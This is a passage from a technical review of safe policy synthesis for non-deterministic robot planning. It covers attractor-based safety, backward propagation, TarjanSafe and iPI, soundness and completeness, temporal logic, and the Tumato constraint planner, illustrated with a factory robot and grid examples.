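Computer scientists have studied such games, mostly with more complex winning conditions, and their results apply here. *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* (2019) defines a player's attractor of a set as all positions from which that player can force the game into the set in zero or more steps. The unsafe region is the adversary's attractor of the fail states. If a game starts outside a player's attractor, the opponent can keep it outside forever. *Universal Algorithms for Parity Games and Nested Fixpoints* (2020) uses this property as a building block for harder games. A robot that starts in a safe state can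 therefore stay among the safe states indefinitely.

*Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) shows that in a wider class of games, which includes this one, exactly one player can force a win from any given position, so each state is either safe or unsafe. The paper also shows that both players have winning strategies that depend only on the current position. A policy that maps states to actions is therefore sufficient, and remembering its whole history would not make a robot safe in any additional state.

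In the 5 × 5 grid above, each cell's round number is the number of moves the adversary needs to force the agent onto the border. From a cell numbered 3, it can force the agent first to the centre, then to an inner corner, then onto the border. If the drift is random instead, the agent will usually stay off the border longer. But under any policy, the probability of reaching the border within every three moves is at least some fixed positive number, so the agent eventually reaches it with probability 1.

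The same reading can also be used to limit how long a task takes. In *Dominance Pruning and Heuristics in Optimal Adversarial Non-Deterministic Planning*, Tollund and Torralba compute policies that minimize the worst-case cost of reaching a goal, for critical tasks that must finish within a predictable time. In the gripper example, the strong solution takes at most two actions, while the strong cyclic one has no finite worst-case cost.

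### Adding a wait action

If the agent on the 5 × 5 grid can also wait, and waiting always leaves it in the same cell, then all nine inner cells become safe because the agent can stay in any of them forever. The unsafe region shrinks from 25 cells to the 16 on the border.

This does not help the agent get anywhere. Let the goal be the middle of the right inner edge. The agent can move there from the centre, but the same move may take it to an inner corner, where waiting is the only safe action because any move risks the border. A policy that must both stay safe and guarantee the goal therefore cannot move from the centre. It cannot move from the other three edge cells either, since their only safe moves lead inwards and may end in the centre. For example, `move_down` from the cell above the centre may drift into the goal, but it may also take the agent to the centre. The goal is therefore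 guaranteed only if the agent is already there. The fairness assumption does not change this, because retrying cannot get the agent safely out of a corner.

The 7 × 7 grid is better even without waiting. The goal is again the middle of the right inner edge. The agent moves inwards in the leftmost and rightmost inner columns, towards the middle row in the other columns, and right in the middle row. None of these moves can end in an inner corner or on the border, and the goal stays reachable from every cell, so under fairness the agent reaches it from all 20 other safe cells.

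Waiting also shows why the starting values in value iteration matter. For an inner corner of the 5 × 5 grid, the four moves have value 1 and waiting has the value of the corner itself, so the recursion becomes

V(corner) = min(1, 1, 1, 1, V(corner)).

Both 0 and 1 satisfy this equation. Jain and colleagues note that the recursion can have several solutions whenever a policy can loop without harm, and that the smallest is the correct one. They prove that value iteration finds it when all values start at 0. If they all started at 1, value iteration would never identify the waiting agent as safe.

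The assumption that a robot can stop does not hold for every machine. A wheeled robot on a level floor can usually stand still, but an aeroplane in flight cannot. A robot standing still in a corridor is safe from its own actions but may be in the way of another vehicle. The factory robot has no "wait" action, but `charge` does the same job at the charger, because executing it when the battery is ok and the belt is off leads back to the same state.

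Schmalz and Jain use the same technique for robots that stop when their task is done. They give each goal state an action that leads back to it, so stopping there becomes a harmless loop. On the 5 × 5 grid, if the agent is allowed to stop only at the goal, the goal is safe and the other 24 cells are unsafe.

### Working backwards from the fail states

Value iteration recalculates every state in every round, even if nothing near it has changed. Schmalz and Jain describe a more economical algorithm, which they call Prop-𝒰 because it propagates unsafety backwards. They adapted it from an algorithm for reachability games, the general form of the game against the outcomes. It works as follows:

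1. Put all fail states in a queue.
2. Take a state s′ out of the queue and find every pair (s, a) in which s′ is a possible outcome of action a in state s. Mark each of these actions as unsafe in s.
3. If all actions of a state s now carry the mark, s is unsafe. Add it to the queue unless it has been there before.
4. Stop when the queue is empty. Every state that never entered the queue is safe.

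The algorithm can keep a counter of each state's unmarked actions instead of re-examining all of them each time. *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* uses such counters and creates a state's counter only when the growing region first reaches that state. On the 5 × 5 grid without waiting, the border cells reduce the counter of each inner corner from four to zero. They reduce the counter of each middle edge cell from four to one, leaving only the inward move. The inner corners then reduce the centre's counter to zero, and the centre removes the last remaining move of each middle edge cell.

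The states that enter the queue are exactly the unsafe ones. A state enters only if each of its actions has an outcome from which the adversary can already force a failure. A state that never enters has at least one unmarked action, and all outcomes of that action are also states that never enter. From such a state, a policy that always picks unmarked actions therefore reaches only other states that never enter the queue, none of which is a fail state.

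Let m be the number of applicable state-action pairs and b the largest number of outcomes of any action. (Schmalz and Jain call m the number of actions, but they count each state's actions separately.) In the worst case, backward propagation takes time proportional to bm, which is at least the number of possible transitions. Schmalz and Jain consider it unlikely that any algorithm can improve on this. *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* lists the corresponding linear bound for reachability and safety games.

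For the factory robot, n is 32, m is 80 and b is 3, because `receive_workpiece` has three outcomes. The queue starts with the eight fail states. The algorithm marks `move_to_corridor` in the eight workstation states with the belt running, finds that each of these states still has `stop_conveyor`, and finishes without adding a state. The unsafe region contains only the fail states, so the one-step test is sufficient for this robot.

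Larger models are difficult because the initial queue is so long. A safety condition usually involves a few variables, and every combination of values for the others is a separate fail state. If the factory model had 20 more two-valued variables, the same belt rule would describe more than eight million fail states instead of eight. Schmalz and Jain tested models with up to 80 integer variables bounded by 70. If each variable can take 70 values, there are more than 10^147 combinations. Backward propagation ran out of memory while still listing the fail states.

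Schmalz and Jain also tried to store whole sets of states in binary decision diagrams, graphs that can represent a very large set compactly if it has a regular structure. The diagrams could hold the fail states, but after a few steps of propagation they grew so large that the program ran out of memory again. Schmalz and Jain conclude that working backwards does not suit problems of this type.

### Searching forwards from one state

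To check whether one particular state is safe, a planner can instead search forwards from that state. It may find a safe policy that visits few states, in which case it does not have to examine the rest of the model. If the factory robot is at the charger with the battery ok and the belt off, `charge` leads back to the same state, so a policy with this one entry proves the state safe.

Jain and colleagues developed a forward search called TarjanSafe as part of a method for finding faulty decisions in learned policies. The program picks an action in the current state, then examines each state the action could lead to in the same way. If one of those states is unsafe, the program rejects the action and tries the next one. If a state has no actions left to try, it is unsafe, and the program records this to avoid examining it again.

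When the search loops back to a state it is still examining, it provisionally treats the loop as harmless, although that may depend on outcomes it has not reached yet. TarjanSafe therefore uses Robert Tarjan's 1972 algorithm for finding groups of states that can all reach one another. The search records a state as safe only after it has finished the whole group and returned to the state through which it entered.

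Let |π_min-safe| be the number of states that the smallest safe policy can visit. In the best case, TarjanSafe tries this policy's actions first, and its running time is proportional to |π_min-safe|. No method can prove a policy safe in less time, because it must at least check that none of these states is a fail state.

Schmalz and Jain show that the worst case is exponential. Their example has a start state, then d layers of two states each, then an end state. Every state has a single action. From the start state and from each layer except the last, the action may lead to either state of the next layer. From the last layer, it leads to the end state, and from the end state, it leads back to the start. There are no fail states, so every state and action is trivially safe.

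TarjanSafe follows one route to the end state and finds that the end state loops back to the start. It cannot yet record the end state as safe, because the start is still under examination. So it goes back one layer, takes the other outcome, and examines the end state again. The same happens at every layer, so with d layers it records nothing until it has followed all 2^d routes. Increasing the number of layers from five to 30 increases the number of states from 12 to 62, but the number of routes from 32 to more than a billion. Backward propagation would finish this example immediately, because its queue would start empty.

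Schmalz and Jain give the worst case as at least 2^m, up to a constant factor. Their example has m = 2d + 2 actions but only 2^d routes, so it supports a weaker but still exponential bound of about 2^(m/2).

Their own algorithm, iPI (for "improved policy iteration"), avoids the repeated work. A simpler version, nPI, starts with any policy and assumes that all states other than the fail states are safe. It then goes through the states that the policy can reach, starting with those furthest along, and marks a state as unsafe if each of its actions has an outcome already known to be unsafe. If it meets no unsafe state, the policy is safe. If it marks the starting state, no safe policy exists. Otherwise, it builds a new policy that avoids marked outcomes wherever it can, and repeats.

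The algorithm always terminates, because every unsuccessful round marks at least one new state. If the starting state is unmarked but the new policy can still reach a marked state, some unmarked state along the way must lead directly to a marked one. The policy avoids actions with marked outcomes whenever possible, so every action in that unmarked state must have a marked outcome, and the algorithm now marks the state. There are at most n such rounds, each taking time at most proportional to bm, so the worst-case running time is proportional to bmn.

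iPI builds and checks the new policy in a single pass. In each pass it keeps a list of the states it has seen and does not expand any of them twice, so it goes through the 62 states of the 30-layer example once and is done. It also tries the actions of each state in a fixed order, because profiling showed that calculating the best choice each time cost more than it saved.

One pass can still give a wrong answer, as Schmalz and Jain show with a small model. The start state has two actions, one leading to state x and the other to state y. The only action in x may lead to y or to a fail state, and the only action in y leads back to x. The search first goes to x and then to y, which it provisionally accepts because y leads back to x. It then finds that the action in x may end in failure and marks x as unsafe. Back at the start, it tries the other action and accepts y because y is on the list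 of seen states and has no mark, although y leads straight to x. iPI therefore repeats the pass whenever it has met an unsafe state. The next pass marks y and then the start as unsafe.

The running times compare as follows, assuming for the best case that a safe policy exists:

| Algorithm | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Backward propagation (Prop-𝒰) | number of fail states | bm |
| TarjanSafe | \|π_min-safe\| | exponential in m |
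| nPI and iPI | \|π_min-safe\| | bmn |

If no safe policy exists, each algorithm can stop as soon as it has proved the starting state unsafe, which may take only a step or two. For the factory robot, bm is 240 and bmn is 7,680, so the choice of algorithm hardly matters. Both bounds are polynomial, but with a million states the extra factor of n could make iPI a million times slower than backward propagation in the worst case.

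### How the algorithms perform

Jain and colleagues compared TarjanSafe with value iteration and with two search methods for Markov decision processes, LRTDP and LAO*, which they adapted to worst-case outcomes. Their test problems included stacking blocks, controlling a pendulum and driving the truck along its line. They took up to 1,000 states per problem from runs in which a learned policy failed, and allowed each algorithm 30 minutes and 12 GB of memory per state.

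Value iteration almost always ran out of memory while building the set of states. TarjanSafe was the fastest overall and settled most states in a fraction of a second, because it often found a safe loop within a few steps. LRTDP was slightly slower in general but did a little better on the hardest unsafe states.

Schmalz and Jain scaled up most of these problems and compared iPI with TarjanSafe, with a 15-minute limit and the same amount of memory. They found no significant difference across all problems. iPI solved almost every case within a second. They also tested iPI with three action orders: the order in the model, the learned policy's preferences, and a random order. The model's order was the fastest, apparently because sorting or shuffling the actions takes time. Using the learned policy's preferences did not lead to safe policies noticeably sooner.

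The algorithms differed on Flappy Bird, a new test problem named after the mobile game. A bird has to fly from left to right past fixed obstacles. Each move takes it up or down and may also carry it to the right. When it reaches the right-hand side, it starts again from the left, so a safe policy keeps it flying forever. As in the layered example, many routes belong to one long loop, and TarjanSafe cannot record any of them as safe until it closes the loop. For safe states, iPI's advantage over TarjanSafe grew exponentially. For unsafe states, there was no significant difference, because both algorithms could prove the starting state unsafe before following many routes.

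Schmalz and Jain designed Flappy Bird to expose the weakness of TarjanSafe, so it shows that the exponential case can arise in a plausible task, but not how often it does. TarjanSafe did just as well as iPI on the problems they took from earlier work. iPI's advantage is that it protects against hard problems without performing worse on easy ones.

They call iPI the best current algorithm for deciding state safety within their framework, but they did not test it against planners built for reaching goals, so a good goal planner might be faster. Such a planner could answer the same question using the artificial-goal reduction described earlier. They name PR2, the successor to the PRP planner that Mokhtari and colleagues used as a benchmark. Running it would have required translating their models into a different planning language, which they describe as an open research problem. They also wanted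 to compare algorithms made specifically for avoiding fail states.

The experiments are also less relevant to a planner like Tumato, which must provide an entry for every valid state instead of judging one state at a time. Backward propagation gives the answer for all states in a single sweep, and an ordinary computer has enough memory for even Vermaelen and Holvoet's larger model.

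## What soundness and completeness promise

Planners are often described as "sound and complete", but "complete" has two meanings. In their 2025 paper, Vermaelen and Holvoet call a policy complete if every possible state has an action or set of actions. *PRP Rebooted* (2023), which describes the planner PR2, calls the planner complete because it will eventually find a strong cyclic plan if one exists. A planner can have either property without the other, so they need separate names:

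- Soundness means that whatever the planner returns satisfies every stated rule of the model.
- Policy completeness means that every valid state has an entry in the policy. A state is valid unless the designer has excluded it by an assumption.
- Solver completeness means that the planner finds a policy of the required kind if one exists.

Three bad planners show that none of these properties implies another. The first, for the factory robot, always returns a policy with a single entry, which executes `charge` at the charger when the battery is ok, the robot is empty and the belt is off. This planner is sound because the entry breaks no rule. But the policy has no entry for 31 states, and the planner never finds a delivery policy, although one exists.

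Another planner always returns `move_to_workstation_2` when the robot is in the corridor and `move_to_corridor` when it is anywhere else. Its policy is complete because all 32 states have an entry that the robot can execute. But the robot would leave a workstation with its belt running and would never pick up a workpiece.

The last planner tries every policy for one given starting state and returns the first that meets the specification. If they all fail, it returns the last one it tried, without a warning. It has solver completeness but is unsound, because on the 5 × 5 grid it returns a policy that can take the agent onto the border. Its policies may also lack entries for states that the robot cannot reach from the start.

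That last gap is normal in FOND planning. *Iterative Depth-First Search for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning* (2022) defines a policy as a partial function, so some states may have no action. It also requires the policy to be closed, meaning that it has an action for every non-goal state it can reach. PR2 therefore has soundness and solver completeness but not policy completeness. If somebody pushes the robot into a state that no modelled outcome leads to, a complete policy still has an action for that state, which is why Vermaelen and Holvoet ask for policy completeness.

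### Why the robot stays out of fail states

Let V be the set of valid states, F the set of fail states, and π(s) the set of actions that the policy selects in state s. The safety proof needs four conditions:

- Start: the robot starts in a state that is in V and not in F.
- Coverage: every state in V has an entry, and the robot can execute the actions in it.
- Test: no action in π(s) has an outcome in F, for any s in V. This is the one-step test.
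- Closure: no action in π(s) has an outcome outside V, for any s in V.

Let s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on be the states of any run. We show by induction that every sₙ is in V and not in F. The start condition gives this for s₀. Now suppose it holds for sₙ. By coverage, the policy has an entry for sₙ, so the robot executes it, and sₙ₊₁ is one of the outcomes of an action in that entry. Then sₙ₊₁ is not in F by the test condition, and it is in V by closure. The claim therefore holds for every state of the run, however long it lasts.

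The induction step doesn't depend on sₙ satisfying the rules, so even if the robot starts in a valid fail state, every state after the first is permitted.

If an entry contains several actions, the robot must evaluate the new state as soon as the first of them takes effect. It must also abandon any other action still running, unless the new entry contains it.

If the designer excludes no states, V contains every combination of values. Closure then holds automatically, because every outcome is one of those combinations. For the factory robot, the one-step test and an entry for each of the 32 states are therefore enough.

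### States excluded by assumption

The proof fails the closure condition if a designer excludes a state that the robot can reach. Suppose the designer excludes the border and the four inner corners of the 5 × 5 grid. The start, coverage and test conditions can all hold for the five remaining cells, but the robot may drift from the centre into an inner corner, for which the policy has no entry.

The remedy is to treat excluded states as forbidden outcomes, so that an action passes only if every outcome is in V and not in F. Because every cell on this grid is unsafe, the designer would then have to keep excluding cells until none was left.

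An assumption can be wrong for less obvious reasons. Suppose the designer of the factory robot assumes that the robot is never at the charger with a workpiece on board, because it should deliver first. But if the battery runs low during a delivery, charging takes priority, and the shortest plan from the corridor is `move_to_charger` followed by `charge`. Unless the planner also keeps its plans out of the states that the assumption excludes, the robot will arrive at the charger loaded and have no instruction to charge.

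Checking the outcomes of actions would reveal this mistake, but not a false assumption that the battery is never low at a workstation, because no action in the model drains the battery. The check must therefore also cover changes that the monitoring module can report on its own.

Vermaelen and Holvoet expressly leave aside how to model assumptions. In one part of their 2025 paper they promise an action for every possible state, and in another part for all reachable states. An action for each reachable state is enough for the proof, but only if "reachable" includes every state that can result from the alternative effects and outside events the guarantee is meant to cover.

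### Does the policy reach its goal?

Vermaelen and Holvoet also argue that their policies are strong cyclic if the outcomes are fair towards nominal effects. Their argument is a short proof by contradiction. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. The model has finitely many states.
2. Every state that the robot can reach has an entry in the policy.
3. Every state has a distance from the goal, a whole number that is 0 only at the goal.
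4. In every state short of the goal, the nominal effect of the selected action leads to a state with a smaller distance.
5. If the robot executes an action in the same state infinitely often, the action's nominal effect occurs there infinitely often.

Suppose a run never reaches the goal. It cannot stop for lack of an entry, so it goes on forever. Since there are finitely many states, the run visits some of them infinitely often. Let s be one of these with the smallest distance to the goal. The nominal effect of the action in s leads to a state s′ nearer to the goal. By fairness, s′ follows s infinitely often, so the run also visits s′ infinitely often. This contradicts the choice of s.

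Fairness has to hold in each state separately. The gripper's `lift` might succeed every time while `carry_low` drops the part every time. Such a run contains infinitely many nominal effects, but none from `carry_low`, so the part never reaches the box. Vermaelen and Holvoet state the assumption more loosely, saying that if the robot executes an action repeatedly, its nominal effect will occur. An action that always works in one state and never in another would satisfy that wording, but the argument would still fail.

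Standard fairness allows a different argument. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) points out that an infinite fair run visits every state that is reachable from a state it keeps returning to. It is therefore enough for the goal to remain reachable through some combination of outcomes. If only nominal effects are certain to recur, those effects alone must lead to the goal, so premise 4 is necessary.

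### Plans that send the robot back and forth

Premise 4 does not follow from the fact that every state has a valid plan. Tumato solves a separate constraint satisfaction problem for each valid state and keeps only the first step of each solution. The discarded steps may have been the ones that made progress.

Suppose the factory robot is empty, its battery is ok, the belt is off, and its goal is to be loaded. From the corridor, one valid plan is `move_to_workstation_2`, `move_to_corridor`, `move_to_workstation_1`, `receive_workpiece`. This plan includes a detour, but it is safe and reaches the goal. From workstation 2, a valid plan is `move_to_corridor`, `move_to_workstation_1`, `receive_workpiece`. If the policy keeps only the first step of each plan, the robot drives back and forth between the corridor and workstation 2 forever. Every action succeeds, so fairness cannot break the loop.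 The belt stays off throughout, and the safety proof still holds.

Shortest plans would rule this out. Let d(s) be the length of the shortest plan from s, counting only nominal effects. After the first step of that plan, the remaining steps form a plan of length d(s) − 1, so the value of d at the next state is at most d(s) − 1. In the example, the shortest plan from the corridor has two steps, and the first is `move_to_workstation_1`.

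*OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2011) avoids the problem by building plans backwards from the goal. Each round adds states with an action that can lead into the set already covered, so the round number can serve as the distance. If some of an action's outcomes fall outside that set, the plan does not guarantee progress at every attempt, and reaching the goal depends on fairness.

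Tumato does have some protection against such loops. Vermaelen and Holvoet mention that it automatically adds constraints "to obtain conflict-free plans", but they don't explain how these constraints work. For the general method, they refer to *Sound and complete reactive UAV behavior using constraint programming* (Tung Dinh, Cruz Torres and Holvoet, 2018), which presented the original planner for drones.

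One rule that would work is to require every new plan to agree with all entries fixed so far, and to use the same actions whenever it returns to the same state. If the nominal effects of the finished policy still formed a loop, one state in that loop would have had its entry fixed last. The plan from that state would have had to follow the earlier entries around the loop and then repeat its own first step, so it could never have reached the goal and the planner would have rejected it.

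A designer who does not know which rule the planner uses can test the finished policy instead. For an entry with one action, the test follows the nominal effect to the next state and continues until it reaches a goal or repeats a state. If an entry has several actions, the test must follow each one, because any of them may take effect first. A policy that passes this test satisfies premise 4, taking the largest possible number of remaining steps as the distance. PR2 makes a comparable check on its own results. *PRP Rebooted* reports that PR2 accepts a controller only after establishing that the goal stays reachable throughout.

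### Policies that exist but go unfound

Vermaelen and Holvoet write that the constraint solver will find a sound and complete policy if one exists. This claim needs qualifying because the designer sets a maximum plan length, and the solver cannot distinguish a state whose shortest plan exceeds that limit from a state with no plan. The limit applies only to planning, not to how long the robot can run.

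For the factory robot, the smallest sufficient limit is four steps. For example, if the robot is at workstation 2, empty, with the battery ok and the belt on, it must stop the belt, move to the corridor, move to workstation 1 and receive a workpiece. Eight of the 32 states need four steps. With a limit of three, the planner would report failure even though a policy exists. Without the belt rule, three steps would be enough from every state, so adding a safety rule can make a limit too short when it was long enough before.

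Other planners have similar limits. Geffner and Geffner translate the planning problem into a logical formula for a policy with at most k internal states. They prove that, for any k, every solution of the formula is a strong cyclic policy. Their completeness theorem holds only if k is at least the number of situations the policy has to tell apart, ignoring facts that no longer matter. If the formula has no solution for a small k, it may still have one for a larger k.

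A bound that is certain to be large enough is called a completeness threshold. Kurz and Abdulaziz (2026) use the diameter of the transition system, which is the length of the longest of the shortest paths between pairs of states. Calculating the diameter exactly is impractical for models described by variables, so their algorithm bounds the diameters of small subsystems and combines the results into an upper bound for the whole system. Kurz and Abdulaziz are transferring the proof of this algorithm from one proof-checking program to another. For a planner with state rules, the paths should contain only permitted actions, because the rules can make the shortest path longer.

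Vermaelen and Holvoet report that performance worsens as the maximum plan length grows, because the planner has to find the best way to restore safety, not just any way.

Tumato can also miss policies because of how it restores safety. It requires the next state to satisfy the rules even when the current one does not, so it can handle a valid fail state only if the robot can return to safety in one step. Suppose a robot moves along a row of six cells, one cell at a time, can wait anywhere, and must stay out of cells 1 and 2. If pushed into cell 1, it needs two moves to get out. The planner finds no solution for that cell and returns no complete policy, even though a simple one exists, which is to wait in cells 3 to 6 and move right in cells 1 and 2.

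If the designer assumed that the robot never enters cell 1, the planner would produce a policy, but a robot pushed into that cell would have no instructions. A failure report from the planner therefore does not prove that the robot cannot be made safe. The designer should raise the plan limit and check whether the state named in the report is a fail state that takes several steps to leave.

Solver completeness also depends on the kind of policy the planner seeks. The strong planning algorithm in *OBDD-based Universal Planning* finds a strong plan whenever one exists. If the robot arm had only `lift` and `carry_low`, the algorithm would correctly report failure, while a strong cyclic planner would correctly return a policy.

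### State rules in temporal logic

Vermaelen and Holvoet translate Tumato's rules into linear temporal logic (LTL) to give them an exact meaning. They use the operators G ("always"), F ("eventually") and X ("in the next state"). A reaction rule, which forces or forbids an action a under a condition c, becomes G(c → a) or G(c → ¬a). A state rule with condition b becomes GXb, which requires b to hold after every step.

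The X reflects how the planner treats fail states. Gb would also require b to hold in the starting state, which no policy can satisfy if the robot starts where b is false. GXb allows such a start but requires b to hold from the next step on.

Their case study shows that a state rule can be easier to get right than a formula about a sequence of events. A robot picks up an object, secures it, drives through a corridor, releases it and drops it off. It must never be in the corridor with an unsecured object. One of their formulas for this is

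G((object ∧ ¬secured) → X(secured R ¬corridor)),

where p R q means that q must hold up to and including the moment when p becomes true, and forever if p never does. This formula forbids too much. At the drop-off point, the robot releases the object, so for a moment it has an unsecured object on board. From then on, the formula bars it from the corridor until something is secured again, even after it has dropped the object off. If the empty robot stops in the corridor on its way back, which is a modelled alternative effect, it violates the formula. Their other version follows the pattern of a state rule,

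G(X((object ∧ ¬secured) → ¬corridor)),

and does not have this problem.

### Can LTL cover alternative outcomes?

Vermaelen and Holvoet claim that when actions have alternative effects, LTL cannot reason about different possible futures or guarantee safety across all outcomes. They suggest computation tree logic (CTL), which has operators for branching futures, and write the state rule as A(GXb), where A means "on all paths".

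The standard semantics of LTL already provides this guarantee. A single run either satisfies an LTL formula or does not, and a system satisfies the formula if all its runs do. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* states the same convention: an LTL property must hold for all paths. Each alternative effect produces further runs, and if one of them enters a fail state, the system violates GXb. A(GXb) therefore expresses the same requirement with the A written out. (In strict CTL, every temporal operator needs its own path operator, so the rule would be AG AX b, which is again equivalent.)

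Their own translation contains what is needed. It describes an action with several outcomes as

G((s₁ ∧ a) → X(s₂ ∨ s₃ ∨ …)),

with one term for each possible next state. A model checker that verifies GXb against this description examines every outcome. Vermaelen and Holvoet's own 2023 paper says that LTL can take all contingencies into account. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) also cites several works on non-deterministic planning for LTL goals.

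LTL cannot express some properties about what is possible, including the condition that distinguishes strong cyclic policies from weak ones. That condition is that from every state the robot can reach, some run leads to the goal. In CTL it is written AG EF goal, where E means "on some path". LTL can express only the consequence that matters in practice, which is that every fair run reaches the goal.

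Vermaelen and Holvoet say that the bias towards nominal effects cannot be expressed directly in LTL either. The fairness part of it can. For each state s and each action a that the policy selects there, the assumption is

GF(s ∧ a) → GF(s ∧ a ∧ X nominal(s, a)),

where GF means "again and again without end" and nominal(s, a) is the intended next state. The planner's preference for quick ways of restoring safety is different, because it compares policies with one another and an LTL formula describes single runs.

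### Goals that change on the way

The translation of prioritized goals needs a correction. Let c₁ be the condition for the more important goal and c₂ the condition for the less important goal g₂. Vermaelen and Holvoet write

G((c₂ ∧ ¬c₁) → ((c₂ ∧ ¬c₁) U (g₂ ∨ ¬c₂))),

where p U q means that p holds until q becomes true, and that q does become true. Take c₁ as "battery low", c₂ as "loaded" and g₂ as "free". If the battery runs low during a delivery, c₁ becomes true before the robot has unloaded, and the formula is false, although the robot rightly goes off to charge. The formula should also allow the wait to end when c₁ becomes true. In their case study, Vermaelen and Holvoet do write it that way.

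The corrected formula does not guarantee regular deliveries. A robot whose battery always runs low before it reaches the workstation satisfies the formula without ever making a delivery. The strong cyclic argument does not rule this out, because it assumes that the goal stays the same and that only the robot's actions change the state. Vermaelen and Holvoet mention a milder version of the problem, in which the robot has to return to the charger more often because the monitoring module reports the battery as ok too early. To guarantee deliveries, the designer must also show that one charge lasts for at least one delivery, including retries.

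### Replanning at run time

A robot can plan for the expected outcomes and replan when something else happens, instead of computing a policy in advance. Vermaelen and Holvoet object that replanning may fail because no suitable plan exists, and that nobody would discover this until the robot was running.

In *How Much Does a Household Robot Need To Know* (2013), Nebel, Dornhege and Hertle worked out when replanning is still reliable. Their robot has to tidy two rooms without knowing in advance which objects are there, so nobody can list its states beforehand. It adds objects to its model as it finds them, plans with an ordinary planner for deterministic problems, and checks the result of each action.

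Nebel and colleagues define soundness and completeness by comparison with strong cyclic planning. Replanning is complete if, whenever a strong cyclic plan exists, the ordinary planner finds a plan from every state that the strong cyclic plan could reach. Any complete ordinary planner achieves this. Replanning is sound if the robot only follows plans that are possible runs of a strong cyclic plan, so it must not start if no such plan exists. Soundness is much harder to achieve, and they note that in general it requires solving the non-deterministic problem after all.

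They therefore look for a condition that makes soundness automatic, and find that having no dead ends is enough. If the goal can still be reached from every state that any sequence of actions and outcomes could lead to from the start, the robot can always plan again. The robot arm with `carry_high` fails this condition because the part may end up on the floor. Without `carry_high`, it meets the condition, and replanning works as long as failures do not persist.

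Some earlier work required every action to be reversible, which is stricter. A household robot cannot undo throwing away rubbish, but it may still be able to finish tidying.

Checking for reachable dead ends is PSPACE-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as ordinary deterministic planning. If there are dead ends and the robot has to avoid them, the problem is EXP-hard, like non-deterministic planning itself, and may take exponential time. Both results are in terms of the length of the model's description, whereas the bounds for backward propagation are in terms of the number of states and actions. Nebel and colleagues left rigorous proofs of their soundness and completeness claims to future work. They implemented the method as a proof of concept on a mobile robot that is also called PR2, and report no success rates.

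The condition covers goals but not safety rules. To cover safety, the designer would have to remove every unsafe action from the model before the robot starts. For the factory robot, this only requires adding "conveyor off" to the precondition of `move_to_corridor`. Then no permitted state leads to a fail state, each goal stays within reach, and replanning is as safe as a policy. If the unsafe region extends beyond the fail states, the designer must first compute that region, which is most of the work of finding a safe policy.

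The advantage of replanning over a table of first steps is that the robot keeps its whole plan until something unexpected happens. A plan with a detour through workstation 2 therefore wastes time but still gets the robot to workstation 1.

### Model checking on board

*Real-Time Model Checking* describes a robot that makes its plans with a small model checker while it drives. The robot has a laser scanner and a low-powered Raspberry Pi computer, and its only behaviours are driving straight and turning left or right. When it detects an obstacle, it labels a fixed model of 15 states with the current measurements and looks for a violation of the property

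¬(safe U (safe ∧ horizon)),

where "horizon" means that the way ahead appears to be free. A violation is a path that stays safe until the robot can drive straight on, and the robot uses this path as its plan of two to four steps.

This reverses the usual role of the model checker and weakens the guarantee. An LTL property must hold on all paths, so one path is enough to violate it. The search therefore shows only that a safe path exists in the model, whereas Tumato's one-step test shows that every outcome of the chosen actions is safe. Safety comes from measuring constantly and from halting the robot when an obstacle is too close and there is no plan.

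The paper also gives an informal proof that no obstacle can enter a safe zone around the robot while it drives straight. The proof assumes that nothing else moves and that the robot looks far enough ahead to cover the distance it travels between two measurements. The look-ahead area defined in the paper is too short by the radius of the safe zone, and the proof works only if that radius is added. Another informal proof shows that the robot cannot get stuck in a corner by alternately turning left and right. The robot could still get trapped in other ways, for example by repeatedly turning left and driving on.

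Planning never took longer than 22 milliseconds, within the 100-millisecond deadline. In 45 runs from a dead-end passage, the planning robot had no collisions, while a robot that only reacted to the nearest obstacle had three. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. In two pairs of five-minute runs in a larger enclosure, the planning robot again had no collisions and the reactive robot had six. The reactive robot also spent 89 seconds trapped in the passage in one run and 79 seconds in the other.

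The robot has no destination, so its planner offers no guarantee about reaching a goal, but it also needs no map or list of obstacles in advance. Tumato's policy covers every valid state before the robot moves, but an obstacle affects the policy only if the designer has represented it with a variable or an alternative effect.

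## Encoding the problem as constraints

Tumato translates the designer's description into a form that a constraint solver accepts. The solver, a general-purpose program with no robot-specific code, then searches for a policy.

### A small constraint satisfaction problem

A constraint satisfaction problem (CSP) consists of variables, a finite set of possible values for each variable, and constraints that the chosen values must satisfy together. Suppose a robot arm has to fetch a screw, fetch a plate and join them, and there are three time slots. The variables `screw`, `plate` and `join` each take the value 1, 2 or 3, which gives 27 possible assignments. The constraints are

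screw < join, plate < join, screw ≠ plate.

A solver avoids trying all 27 by first removing values that cannot be part of any solution, a step called propagation. Joining cannot happen in slot 1 because there is no earlier slot for fetching, and neither fetching task can happen in slot 3 because there is no later slot for joining. The solver then tries one of the remaining values. If it tries join = 2, both fetching tasks must be in slot 1, which violates the last constraint, so it goes back and tries join = 3. If it then sets screw = 1, only plate = 2 is left, which gives a solution. The other solution swaps the slots of the screw and the plate.

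If there were only two slots, the solver would run out of values and report that no solution exists. This result is a proof because the solver discards only values that cannot work. Tumato uses the same kind of proof to report that a specification is unrealizable, meaning that no policy of the required kind exists. The proof covers only plans up to the chosen maximum length.

### The original Tumato

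Tung Dinh, Cruz Torres and Holvoet presented the original Tumato, a planner for drones, at the 2018 *Planning and Robotics* workshop of the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS). In their next talk there, they combined planning with model checking to obtain guarantees for safety-critical drones.

The original planner assumed that every action has exactly one result. Its policies still offered some protection against unexpected results, because they had an entry for every valid state. Vermaelen mentions preliminary experiments in which this was enough to handle some uncertainty in some systems. But the planner could not rule out an action based on what might go wrong, because its model included only the expected result.

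A Tumato specification is declarative, which means the designer describes the robot and the requirements but not the order of the robot's actions. The file lists the state variables, resources, actions, safety rules and goals. It also sets a maximum plan length, which for the factory robot is five steps, one more than the robot needs. If the designer changes a rule, the planner computes a new policy from the changed file.

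### From the specification to a CSP

Vermaelen and Holvoet explain the translation in words and refer to the 2018 paper for details. The formulas below are one way to write it for the factory robot.

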